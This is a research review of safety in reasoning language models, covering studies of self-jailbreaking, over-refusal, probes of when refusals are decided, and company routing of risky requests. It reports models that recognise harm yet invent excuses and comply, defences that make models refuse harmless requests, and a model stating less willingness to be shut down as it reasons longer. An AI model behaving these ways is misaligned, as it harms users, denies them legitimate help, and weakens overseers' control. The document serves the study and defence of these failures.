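Yong and Bach compared several reasoning models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters with the models they were built from. On StrongReject, the original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of requests, while the reasoning models did so for 60% to 95%. The reasoning models had only 500 thinking tokens, so the effect didn't require very long traces. Yong and Bach counted even mildly harmful answers, so these rates are higher than they would be under a stricter threshold.

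Self-jailbreaking appeared in the traces behind 20% to 60% of the harmful answers. More than 85% of those traces also included a statement that the request was harmful or illegal. Three of the models classified 95% to 99% of the requests correctly when Yong and Bach asked them to label each one safe or unsafe. This is weaker evidence that the models recognised harm than the statements in the traces, because every request was harmful and a model that always replied "unsafe" would have scored 100%.

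### Testing the effect of a single sentence

To find out whether the excuses influence s1.1-7B's decision to help or merely accompany it, Yong and Bach computed two directions in the model's internal state, using a method similar to the one for the refusal direction. One tracks the model's tendency to comply, and the other tracks its estimate of how harmful the request is.

Whenever a trace contained a self-jailbreaking sentence, the researchers went back to just before it and had the model write a different sentence. Everything earlier in the trace stayed the same, so any difference had to come from the changed sentence.

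| Sentence | Change in compliance score | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Replacement | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The excuses therefore shifted the model's internal state toward helping. In a separate test, Yong and Bach increased perceived harmfulness right after a self-jailbreaking sentence, and the model refused more often. These experiments support the idea that the excuses help cause the model to comply, although the detailed measurements come from one 7-billion-parameter model and 102 examples.

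Yong and Bach argue that empty traces make models safer because self-jailbreaking can't occur without a trace. This can explain only part of the effect, since most of the harmful answers in some models came after traces with no self-jailbreaking sentence. The training had also raised s1.1-7B's compliance score at the last token of the request, before the model had written any reasoning, and an empty trace would not reverse that change.

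The results with s1.1-32B in the previous table fit this objection. The chat model it was trained from refused 95.0% of StrongReject requests, and reasoning training reduced this to 49.4%. An empty reasoning trace raised the rate only to 64.8%, recovering about a third of the loss. In OpenThinker-32B, an empty trace recovered almost nine tenths of the loss. How much of the damage depends on the reasoning trace therefore varies between models.

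### Recognising harm but answering anyway

Mao and colleagues use "self-jailbreak" more broadly, for any case in which the model recognises a risk and then answers harmfully. Such cases made up nearly 80% of the unsafe answers they analysed to WildJailbreak requests, and 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1. They sorted these cases by the reasoning that led to the answer.

| Reason for answering | Share of cases across five models |
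|---|---|
| A warning seemed to be enough | 57–59% |
| The user's aim seemed innocent | 37–41% |
| Confused or contradictory logic | 2–5% |

The invented excuses that Yong and Bach describe belong mainly in the second row. More often, the model accepted that the request was harmful, added a warning and answered. Fu and colleagues saw the same failure in GPT-OSS-20b.

Under the broad definition, a model that accepts an innocent explanation may have taken it from the user, because WildJailbreak requests often include a cover story. The requests in Yong and Bach's experiment contained no cover story, so that experiment is better evidence that the model supplied the excuse itself.

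### Training remedies

A small amount of safety training restored most refusals in s1.1-7B. Yong and Bach mixed 50 examples of reasoning about safety rules with the original 1,000 problems and trained the model again from the start. The retrained model refused more than 95% of harmful requests on the safety tests and kept its scores in mathematics and science.

About 37% of the new model's safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking sentences. The training had lowered its compliance score, so it usually refused despite these sentences. A general reluctance to comply could also increase refusals of harmless requests, but the main tests of the model covered only harmful requests and problem-solving.

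Mao and colleagues tried to correct the faulty step in the reasoning and leave the rest intact. One version of their method rewrites the model's analysis of the risk and its plan for responding. Another keeps the original reasoning and adds a passage that corrects it. This second version trains the model to imitate only the correction and the final answer, so that it doesn't also learn the faulty reasoning. Without this precaution, the rate of harmful answers by Qwen3-8B on WildJailbreak rose from 8.0% to 22.4%.

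For Qwen3-32B, rewriting reduced the average rate of harmful answers on five safety tests from 39.8% to 6.1%, while the average score on four reasoning tests fell only from 85.8% to 84.9%. An existing method, SafeKey, reduced harmful answers to 9.6% but lowered the reasoning score to 75.0%. Mao and colleagues built their training examples from harmful requests alone, so rewriting may make the model refuse more harmless requests, which these tests did not measure.

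Another approach trains models to make the safety decision before they generate a chain of thought. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares it with two earlier training methods on StrongReject and 500 ordinary instructions. The trained models refused most harmful requests and relatively few harmless ones, though over-refusal remained noticeable in some cases. Ordinary instructions are an easier test of over-refusal than harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

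*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* warns that current defences may mainly make models refuse more often and do little to help them tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Whether safety training needs long reasoning

Zhang and colleagues compared training examples with different amounts of reasoning, measuring both harmful answers and over-refusal. They fine-tuned four models on 1,000 safe responses to disguised harmful requests and 100 answers to harmless requests from XSTest. Only the responses to the harmful requests differed between versions of the training set.

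The first number in each table cell is the percentage of unsafe responses to harmful requests, averaged over plain and disguised versions. The second is the percentage of harmless XSTest requests that the model refused.

| Reasoning in the training responses | R1 7B | R1 8B | Qwen3-14B | R1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 63.3 / 0.8 | 60.0 / 2.6 | 60.0 / 2.7 | 52.0 / 2.0 |
| Long, copied from DeepSeek-R1 | 38.0 / 2.7 | 36.0 / 1.3 | 58.0 / 2.7 | 31.3 / 0.7 |
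| Long, with risky patterns discouraged | 6.7 / 6.7 | 6.0 / 5.3 | 6.7 / 10.7 | 3.3 / 7.3 |
| Short | 7.3 / 12.0 | 6.0 / 6.7 | 12.7 / 6.0 | 1.3 / 2.7 |
| Fixed checklist of harms | 4.0 / 10.7 | 7.3 / 6.0 | 2.7 / 14.7 | 2.7 / 6.0 |
| None | 63.3 / 10.0 | 34.7 / 2.0 | 1.3 / 4.0 | 26.7 / 3.3 |

Short reasoning and checklists worked about as well as the improved long reasoning. The test used only 50 harmful questions in three versions each, so a single response accounts for a difference of 0.7 percentage points. No format was consistently better at avoiding over-refusal.

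Training on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning worked poorly, even after Zhang and colleagues removed responses that a safety classifier had flagged. They traced much of the problem to examples in which the model rejected the harmful request but went back and forth on whether to play along with the story around it. Removing other risky patterns from the training data made no difference, but removing this hesitation as well reduced successful attacks on R1 7B from 45% to 21%. Longer reasoning gives a model more room to hesitate, but better instructions for writing the examples also removed most of the hesitation.

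Training on examples that pair an empty reasoning trace with a standard refusal had mixed results. It did not make R1 7B safer, but it made Qwen3-14B safer than any other method did, and Qwen3-14B refused only 4.0% of the harmless requests. However, Qwen3-14B's programming score fell from 63.9% to 25.9%, and R1 32B's score on a mathematics test fell from 92.2% to 52.2%. Training a model on empty traces also differs from imposing one on an existing model, since the trained model may still reason when it answers.

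Without the 100 harmless examples, R1 7B gave unsafe responses to at most 2% of harmful requests but refused as many as 54.7% of harmless ones. Adding the examples kept over-refusal at or below 12%. The examples were different from the test requests but came from the same collection, so over-refusal may be higher on harmless requests from other sources.

### Evidence from newer and commercial models

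Longer reasoning can also change what a model writes about itself. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which models do worse as they reason for longer. They also asked models a separate set of safety questions. With longer reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's responses that expressed willingness to be turned off fell from 60% to 47%, though most models' responses stayed stable.

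This result concerns statements about self-preservation. The model didn't have to choose between helping and refusing, so the result doesn't show that longer reasoning makes a model help with harmful requests, and it doesn't measure over-refusal. Claude Sonnet 4 was a commercial model in 2025, but Anthropic has since released several newer generations.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) tested four more recent reasoning models on 1,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak. In most cases, their reasoning stayed largely safe. When it became harmful, the answer was rarely safe. Self-jailbreaking may therefore be less common in newer models but no easier to reverse once it begins.

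Anthropic's evaluations suggest that commercial models behave very differently from the ones in these experiments. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 gave harmless responses to a high share of harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. But newer models are not always safer. In Anthropic's evaluation, Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did.

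Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1 reports that the model refused 0.13% of harmless requests with standard thinking and 0.04% with extended thinking, a difference well within the margins of error. The model gave harmless responses to 98.76% of requests that broke Anthropic's rules, while 19% to 55% of the R1 models' StrongReject responses were safe at their natural length. The tests and graders differ, but an empty trace can do little to improve the safety of a model that already refuses openly harmful requests so reliably.

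## When in the reasoning a refusal is decided

A chat model that writes no reasoning trace must choose whether to refuse or help by the time it starts its answer. A reasoning model could make that choice as it finishes reading the request, partway through the trace, or only when the trace ends. If the first 50 tokens of the trace settle that choice, the next 5,000 may improve the answer but can't make the decision safer. Early decisions could explain why Wu and colleagues found that longer thinking barely changed how often models refused harmful requests.

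The argument from early decisions runs as follows:

1. The outcome is predictable from the model's internal state when the trace begins.
2. A predictable outcome is one the model has already decided.
3. Reasoning that follows a decision can't improve it.

There is good evidence that outcomes are predictable, but this doesn't show that they have already been decided when the prediction is made. A teacher can often predict which pupils will solve a problem even though the pupils still have to work it out.

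### Predicting a refusal from the first token

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora tested four open reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 difficult harmful requests, of which 2,000 were disguised requests from WildJailbreak and 500 came from FORTRESS, a set of adversarial prompts that experts wrote about threats to national security and public safety. The harmless requests came from collections that tend to provoke needless refusals. A final answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four guard models classified it as one.

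For each model, the researchers trained a probe to predict whether the model would refuse or comply, using the final-layer state of the first token in the trace. This is a different task from detecting harmfulness, which probes can do from early layers or after a single loop. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 and a balanced accuracy of 76 to 88%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of refusals and the share of compliant answers that a probe identifies, so guessing gives 50%. These ranges come from scoring harmful and harmless requests separately, so the probes did more than tell the two kinds apart.

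A probe that saw only the text of the first word did little better than chance. The signal in the internal state was weak through most of the request and rose sharply as the model finished reading it. This agrees with the earlier finding that models trained with TARS separated attacks from harmless requests before writing a trace.

However, the text-only comparison used only the first word the model wrote, not the words of the request. A classifier given only the request might predict the outcome about as well, for example by learning which disguises usually work on a given model. That would show only that the outcome depends on the request, not that the model had already determined the outcome.

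### Continuation variance

Ri and colleagues also measured how much the outcome could still vary once part of the trace was in place. Each model wrote eight traces per request. The researchers cut every trace at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of its length, then sampled eight final answers from each cut. If q is the share of those answers that are refusals, then:

continuation variance = 4q(1 − q)

The factor of 4 makes the maximum 1, which occurs when q = 0.5 and the outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss. The value is 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.19 when q = 0.95, and 0 when all the answers agree. With only eight answers per cut, the value would average 0.875 even if both outcomes were equally likely, because eight answers often don't split evenly.

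In all four models, the average was below 0.2 when only the first 20% of the trace was included, and it fell further as more was included. Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth, and that later thinking mostly continues in the direction already set.

An average below 0.2 can arise in very different ways. Every request might be about 95% settled, or 80% of requests might be completely settled and the other 20% still a coin toss, which would give 0.2 × 0.875 = 0.175. In the second case, further thinking could matter a great deal for that 20%.

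Continuation variance compares only answers generated from the same cut in the reasoning trace, so it can miss a reversal between cuts. If all eight answers were refusals at 20% of the trace and all eight were harmful at 100%, the variance would be zero at both points. Researchers have to compare refusal rates at different lengths to detect such reversals.

### Removing, shortening and prolonging the trace

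Ri and colleagues also compared harmful and harmless requests. As they allowed more of the natural trace, three of the models tended to comply more with both, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. The later part of the trace therefore mainly affected how willing the models were to help with either kind of request.

The researchers then used budget forcing to make the models think past their natural stopping point, but this changed little. They didn't add the word "Wait", so nothing in the text encouraged the model to reconsider. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, forced traces made R1 models safer on openly harmful requests. Those traces contained prompts to reconsider, which may explain part of the difference.

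The comparison between thinking on and thinking off used 32 sampled answers per request in each mode, and each request was labelled by the majority. Between 70 and 97% of requests kept the same label in both modes, depending on the model and the type of request. No model improved on both harmful compliance and over-refusal with thinking on. Qwen3-8B, Olmo and Phi-4 tended to help more often with all types of request, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more often. Two looser measures that gave credit for small improvements led to the same conclusion, with Phi-4 as a mild exception.

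An unchanged label is fine if the model was already right, but these models had many mistakes to correct. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B complied with 87% of the harmful requests, and GPT-OSS-20B refused 45% of the harmless ones. The comparison is much stronger evidence than the probe because it changes the thinking, measures the outcome and counts both kinds of error.

### Sentences that seem to deliberate

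Some traces appear to alternate between concerns about harm and reasons to help from one sentence to the next. Ri and colleagues examined whether such passages affect the outcome, using four traces for each of 500 requests. Three commercial models labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. A change from one leaning to the other counted as a swing.

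Only 15 to 34% of traces contained a swing, depending on the model. For each one, the researchers cut the trace just before and just after it and sampled 100 final answers from each version. They found:

- Between 71 and 92% of swings had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate.
- About three quarters happened when the outcome was already locked, meaning that at least 95% of the answers before the swing were of one kind.
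- Of the swings that did have a significant effect, 87 to 98% moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested.

The models wrote one influential swing for every five to eleven traces. The true number may be somewhat higher, because 100 answers on each side would usually miss a shift as small as from 50% to 60%. Most visible hesitation in these models is therefore a poor sign that the decision is still open, but some sentences do have a real effect. Yong and Bach's experiment also found one, since replacing a single excuse changed a model's internal tendency to comply.

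### How much depends on which trace the model writes

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi found that the trace does influence whether a model refuses. They gave four models 2,446 harmful or borderline requests. Each model wrote up to five traces per request and five answers per trace, and an automatic grader scored every answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. The table compares the spread of scores across all answers to a request with the spread among answers that share a trace.

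| Model | Average score | Standard deviation, same request | Standard deviation, same request and trace | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| R1 7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

Part of each drop comes from sample size, since five answers show less spread on average than 25. If a model refused a request 95% of the time whatever its trace contained, the average standard deviation would be about 0.18 over 25 answers and 0.09 over five. The drop in Qwen3-8B is therefore weak evidence, but the drop in GPT-OSS-20B is too large to come from sample size alone.

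Better evidence comes from requests where some traces almost always led to refusal and others almost always led to compliance. Each model had a group of such requests. If the trace made no difference, the chance of a request showing this pattern would be less than one in a million.

Fixing a complete trace doesn't reveal when the outcome was decided, because many traces end by announcing the decision. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore took 32 requests with this pattern for each of R1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They kept the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on, and had the model write the rest ten times from each point.

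In R1 8B, the outcome was often fixed after a single sentence. For one request about identity theft, an opening that treated the crime as something for the model to work out led to an average score of 0.98, while a very similarly worded opening that noted someone was asking about it led to 0.00. The first kind of opening didn't always have this effect, and one scored only 0.18.

Inserting the same two sentences into R1 7B gave scores of 1.00 and 0.13. The sentences came from a different model, so they couldn't simply reflect a decision that R1 7B had already made. Both models were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, so they may have learned the same links between openings and outcomes.

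GPT-OSS-20B settled more gradually on whether to refuse as its reasoning trace progressed. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that models trained by imitation may copy the form of deliberation without its function, whereas GPT-OSS-20B was trained with reinforcement learning and deliberative alignment. It is also larger, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

### How far the two studies agree

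Suppose a model writes five traces for one request, and three always lead to refusal while two always lead to help. Ri and colleagues would report a continuation variance of zero for every trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues would report that the outcome depends entirely on which trace the model writes. These results can both be true because continuation variance leaves out differences between traces.

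Both groups tested Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and their results are fairly consistent. Most requests get the same outcome whichever trace the model writes. GPT-OSS-20B's average standard deviation of 0.045, for example, is what would result if about 9% of requests split evenly between refusal and full compliance and the rest never varied. GPT-OSS-20B's gradual decisions on this small share of requests would barely affect an average over all requests.

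When a model refuses a request on some attempts and helps on others, the outcome can't be fixed before the trace begins. The model reaches essentially the same internal state each time it reads the request, so the difference must come from the tokens it then writes. A probe on the first token can predict the more common outcome but can hardly distinguish between attempts. Its balanced accuracy of 76 to 88% is consistent with some requests having mixed outcomes.

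The studies differ more in how they interpret consistent outcomes. Ri and colleagues describe the trace as largely justifying a decision already made. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that a model could decide during the trace and still reach the same decision every time. Neither sampling more traces nor measuring their agreement can distinguish these possibilities.

### Changing the opening of the trace

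If whether a model refuses is settled early, the beginning of the trace should be the best place to change the outcome. Experiments on the first token support this. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared R1 models with chat models from the same families. On harmful requests, the signal associated with refusal was similar in both groups while the models processed the request, then dropped sharply in the R1 models at the first token they generated.

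Replacing that token with a single word related to safety cut the rate of harmful answers on StrongReject from 37.4% to 4.5% in R1 8B and from 49.2% to 20.1% in R1 7B. An artificial token trained for the same purpose and placed at the end of the request, just before the trace, reduced R1 8B's rate to 2.2%. With a token trained the same way for the start of the request, the rate was 41.9%, so the effect depended on position.

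The trained token also made the models refuse more harmless requests. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 5.2% to 11.6% in R1 8B and from 13.2% to 37.2% in R1 7B. At least in the smaller model, much of the token's effect may be a general increase in refusals.

Correcting a few reasoning steps can also be enough to prevent a harmful answer. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested six open reasoning models that accept images. As each model reasoned, a guard model scored the safety of each step. If the score fell below a threshold, the software discarded the step, inserted the reminder "Wait, think safely" and had the model try again. Across five of the models, this reduced the average success rate of attacks from 44.0% to 5.3%, while accuracy on visual mathematics problems stayed at about 63.5%.

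Ghosal and colleagues then let the software intervene only in the first few steps. Intervening in the first three steps, and often just the first two, was enough to achieve most of the improvement in the three models they tested. They did not try intervening only in later steps, so the experiment does not show whether late reminders would also work.

The content of the reminder mattered more than the additional thinking. Telling the model to "think again" without mentioning safety did not bring its reasoning above the threshold, and neither did sampling up to 20 alternatives for the next step without a reminder. The guard model supplied an outside judgment, so the improvement doesn't show that the reasoning model could have corrected itself.

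Ghosal and colleagues measured the side effects on mathematics problems, which models rarely refuse. Ri and colleagues tested a simpler reminder, a sentence about safety at the start of every reasoning trace, on harmless requests that look suspicious. The refusal gaps below are calculated from their figures.

| Model | Harmful compliance: without → with reminder | Harmless requests refused: without → with reminder | Refusal gap: without → with reminder |
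|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 68.2% | 6.0% → 13.5% | 0.07 → 0.18 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 30.7% | 21.2% → 49.1% | 0.08 → 0.20 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 31.9% | 38.5% → 71.9% | 0.14 → −0.04 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 22.5% | 44.9% → 48.8% | 0.29 → 0.29 |

The reminder increased over-refusal in every model. Ri and colleagues tested nine defences on the four models, and none reduced both kinds of error in any model. However, the reminder widened the refusal gap in Qwen3-8B and Olmo. The gap can widen simply because a model that rarely refused anything has become more cautious, but the change is still a reason not to dismiss the whole effect as indiscriminate refusal.

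### How prediction improves along the trace

If the first token determined the outcome, a probe's predictions should improve little over the rest of the trace. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tracked probe predictions through the traces of seven models. Some probes predicted whether the final answer would be harmful, and others predicted whether the answer to a mathematics problem would be wrong.

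Whether predictions of harmfulness or of mathematical errors levelled off first depended on how Chrabąszcz and colleagues measured progress through each trace. In tokens, predictions of harmfulness levelled off after roughly 1,000, while predictions of mathematical errors were still improving at 4,000, which looks like evidence that safety decisions come early. The order reversed when they measured progress as a share of the trace. Predictions about mathematics were nearly at their best after 5% of the trace, whereas predictions of harm kept improving as the probe read more.

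Their explanation is that the mathematics traces varied sixfold in length, so a fixed number of tokens covers a very different share of each. The plateau at 1,000 tokens may also occur partly because traces about harmful requests tend to end by then. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, for example, the average trace was shorter than 1,000 tokens on most sets of harmful requests.

The probes improved steadily as they read a larger share of the trace, which could mean that some decisions form gradually, or that the model decided early and the probe needed more text to detect the decision. Probes that combined information from many tokens had an average AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.72 for those that read a single token. The features that best predicted harm described where the probe's estimate settled towards the end. So the 1,000-token plateau is not good evidence that later reasoning has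 no influence.

### Whether an early prediction makes thinking useless

Easy decisions should come early, as they did for blunt requests in the example based on Wald's test. Ri and colleagues also say that being able to predict a decision early is not in itself a failure, because the right decision on some requests is obvious.

Probes can predict a model's answer earlier on easy exam questions than on hard ones. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B partway through their traces. On MMLU, where most questions test recall, the probes could predict the answer almost from the start, long before another model could predict it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the probes' accuracy began near chance and improved gradually. Stopping the reasoning once a probe was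 confident saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

The same model can therefore settle some answers immediately and work out others. Nobody has yet sorted safety requests by difficulty and repeated the comparison. But difficulty probably doesn't explain all of Ri and colleagues' results, because their models decided early how to answer disguised requests and were often wrong. Extra thinking did little to correct these confident mistakes.

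A probe can also detect something other than a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, studied puzzles with several possible answers. Just before Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. A probe for the model's final answer was right only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. The final-answer probe scored high when the model was about to write that answer. In a different test, on Qwen3-8B with thinking on, the final answer was easier to read than the candidate being mentioned, so the problem doesn't affect every probe.

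At the first token of a reasoning trace, any words of refusal are usually still far off, and the next word is much the same whether or not the model will refuse. But the probe might be detecting what kind of opening sentence the model is about to write. In the R1 models, that sentence can determine whether the model refuses.

Changing a model's early internal state tests its influence on a decision better than reading that state does. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) did this for decisions about whether to call a software tool, rather than whether to refuse. They could predict the choice before the reasoning began, and pushing the internal state along the corresponding direction reversed it in 7 to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test. The reasoning trace then often contained a justification for the new choice. For refusals, Yang and colleagues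 reduced harmful answers by adding a refusal direction at the first token. Both experiments show that the early state influences the outcome, but they don't rule out an influence from later reasoning.

A small study of medical models suggests that recognising a problem and deciding to refuse can happen at different times. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) translated the models' internal states into words for 20 unsafe clinical requests. Safety concerns appeared in the translations while the models read the request, whether or not they later refused. In the 14 cases that ended in refusal, language about refusing appeared in only 5 at that stage, but in all 14 once the model was writing.

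Only experiments that vary the amount of thinking and count errors on both harmful and harmless requests can show whether thinking improves decisions. Ri and colleagues ran such experiments on four open models, using mostly disguised requests, and found no clear benefit. They did not test models much larger than 20 billion parameters, or requests whose harmful aim is scattered through a long text. Fu and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20b on scattered requests of this kind and found that higher reasoning effort made it much safer. The improvement was too large for the decision to have been fixed before the reasoning began, although their test included no harmless requests.

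## How companies set computation for risky requests

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published policies rarely base the length of a reasoning trace on how risky a request is. Both companies more often send a risky request to a different model or have a separate classifier check it.

### Effort settings and automatic thinking

Developers can choose from five effort settings, from low to max, for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model for general use, according to the company's developer documentation page *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list similar reasoning options for ChatGPT users, from Instant to Extra High for GPT-6, plus a Pro option that runs on Astra.

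People choose computation settings for speed, cost or quality, usually before anyone knows whether a request is risky. When OpenAI added a thinking-time control for GPT-5 in September 2025, ChatGPT kept each user's choice until the user changed it. Someone who picked a fast setting for recipes would have had the same setting for a question about an overdose, unless another part of the system overrode it.

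The model a user gets also depends on their subscription. Since October 2026, most paying users have had GPT-6 Sol in ordinary chats, while users of the Free and low-cost Go plans have had the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report that also covers these two models, compares them on a fixed set of jailbreaks. On high-risk biology, Sol resisted 85.8% of the attacks and Luna 73.8%. OpenAI ran this test without its production classifiers, so the difference between the finished products may be smaller.

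With automatic thinking, the model sets the length of its own reasoning trace. Anthropic lets developers turn thinking off in its Sonnet and Opus models, but it is always on in the more capable Mythos and Fable models. A model with automatic thinking could adjust how much it thinks to the risk of a request, but only as well as it has been trained to.

GPT-6 can also start answering in ChatGPT while it is still thinking, then add more findings later. This shortens the wait but weakens one argument for long traces, because the user may already have read part of the answer by the time the model notices a danger.

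### Sending distress to a reasoning model

OpenAI briefly had a policy of giving sensitive conversations more reasoning. In August 2025, ChatGPT gained a router that chose between a fast chat model and a reasoning model based on the conversation. On September 2, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon use the router for safety as well. If the system detected signs of acute distress, a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking would answer, whichever model the user had selected.

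The company's reason was that its reasoning models, trained with deliberative alignment, followed safety guidelines more consistently and resisted adversarial prompts better. By late September it was testing the system. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the router chose a model for each message separately and that any switch was temporary.

On October 3, 2025, a month after the announcement, OpenAI changed the policy. For users who had selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic option, the router would send messages showing signs of distress to GPT-5 Instant, OpenAI's fast chat model, which could reply sooner. OpenAI had retrained GPT-5 Instant to recognise and respond to distress, and reported that it now handled such conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) confirms the change.

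The two models differed in training as well as in thinking time, so the original policy couldn't isolate the effect of more thinking. Its reversal suggests that training aimed at a particular kind of conversation can replace some of the benefit of a reasoning trace, though it is hard to tell how much. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the October update cut the default model's responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65 to 80%, but that figure doesn't compare the retrained model with GPT-5 Thinking.

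It is unclear whether the October rule still applies. In November 2025, GPT-5.1 Instant began to do some light reasoning on harder questions, which made the two kinds of model less distinct. In December, OpenAI stopped switching Free and Go users to a reasoning model automatically, so they had to select one themselves. ChatGPT has since moved to GPT-6, and OpenAI did not mention routing for distress when it announced that change in October 2026.

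More recent safety work has focused on the information the model has about the user's situation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates for detecting risk that emerges gradually. The GPT-6 Astra card includes tests on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger. Some of these tests add a summary of safety signals from across the user's conversations. For these requests, information from outside the current message may help more than further reasoning about the message itself.

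### Sending biology and cybersecurity to a weaker model

Anthropic adopted nearly the opposite policy in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. Classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation (using a model's output to train a competing one). According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests in place of Fable 5, and the user saw a notice. This fallback happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

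The policy has since become narrower and more detailed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that covers the current Fable 5.2, sets out where each kind of flagged request goes:

| Flagged request | What happens |
|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as building malware | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology that could serve research or weapons, such as virology and toxicology | Opus 5 answers |
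| Some work on developing leading language models | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | No model answers |

In Anthropic's apps, the system reruns the whole flagged request on Opus, labels the response, and keeps using Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Developers who use the API have to set up this fallback themselves. Until they do, a flagged request stops. The Opus models have their own classifiers and can also refuse the request.

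A fallback limits how capable the answer can be, but it doesn't necessarily reduce thinking. Opus can write a long reasoning trace, and running the request a second time adds computation.

That difference was large in Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, which were run with safeguards off. The tests included Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, and is available only to approved organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that Mythos 5 turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. In another test, based on flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Mythos 5 produced 132 complete attacks and Opus 4.8 produced two. If a flagged request gets past every refusal, the attacker therefore gains much less from Opus 4.8 than from Fable 5.

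Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company didn't simply rely on Fable 5 to judge each request. Harmless and harmful biology can involve the same steps. For example, the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, first isolated the toxic parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. People with harmful aims can also describe their work as ordinary research, and if the request doesn't reveal their purpose, the model can't discover it by thinking longer.

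Safeguards against risky requests also weaken the help that legitimate users get. At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests to Fable 5. In August 2026, it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Everyday health questions now mostly go through, but Anthropic still advises professional biologists not to rely on Fable. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after a suspension ordered by the US government, its new cybersecurity classifier for a time flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*.

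### Why the two policies point in opposite directions

For a person in distress, the main danger is a bad answer. The model might miss a warning sign, encourage a harmful plan or fail to mention a crisis line. Better reasoning could prevent these mistakes for nearly everyone the router flags. A user flagged by mistake has to wait somewhat longer and may lose the tone of a model they prefer.

For a request about a pathogen, the main danger is giving a good answer to someone who would misuse it. More computation might improve the model's decision about whether to help, but it also improves the answer if the model wrongly decides to help. A company can avoid this problem by having one system spend computation on judging the request and a less capable system write the answer.

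OpenAI's router reacted to signs of distress, and Anthropic's classifiers react to subjects where misuse could be catastrophic. Both systems select requests for their possible consequences, whether or not the model is unsure what to do, so neither policy closely follows the argument from uncertainty. Selecting by consequences makes sense for rare, severe harms, since a model can be confident and wrong, but it also includes many easy requests.

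OpenAI's third option for biology and cybersecurity is a stricter refusal rule, which it trained Astra to follow and can switch on for accounts it considers high-risk. The model and the amount of thinking stay the same. According to the card, the stricter rule covers a wider range of requests that have both good and bad uses. The user's record provides some of the evidence about intent that a single request lacks.

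### A cheap screen and then a reasoning check

Checking every message with a large reasoning model would take a lot of computation, so OpenAI checks all conversations with Astra in two stages. A fast classifier first decides only whether the content concerns either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, determines which threat category, if any, the response belongs to and blocks the response if the risk is high.

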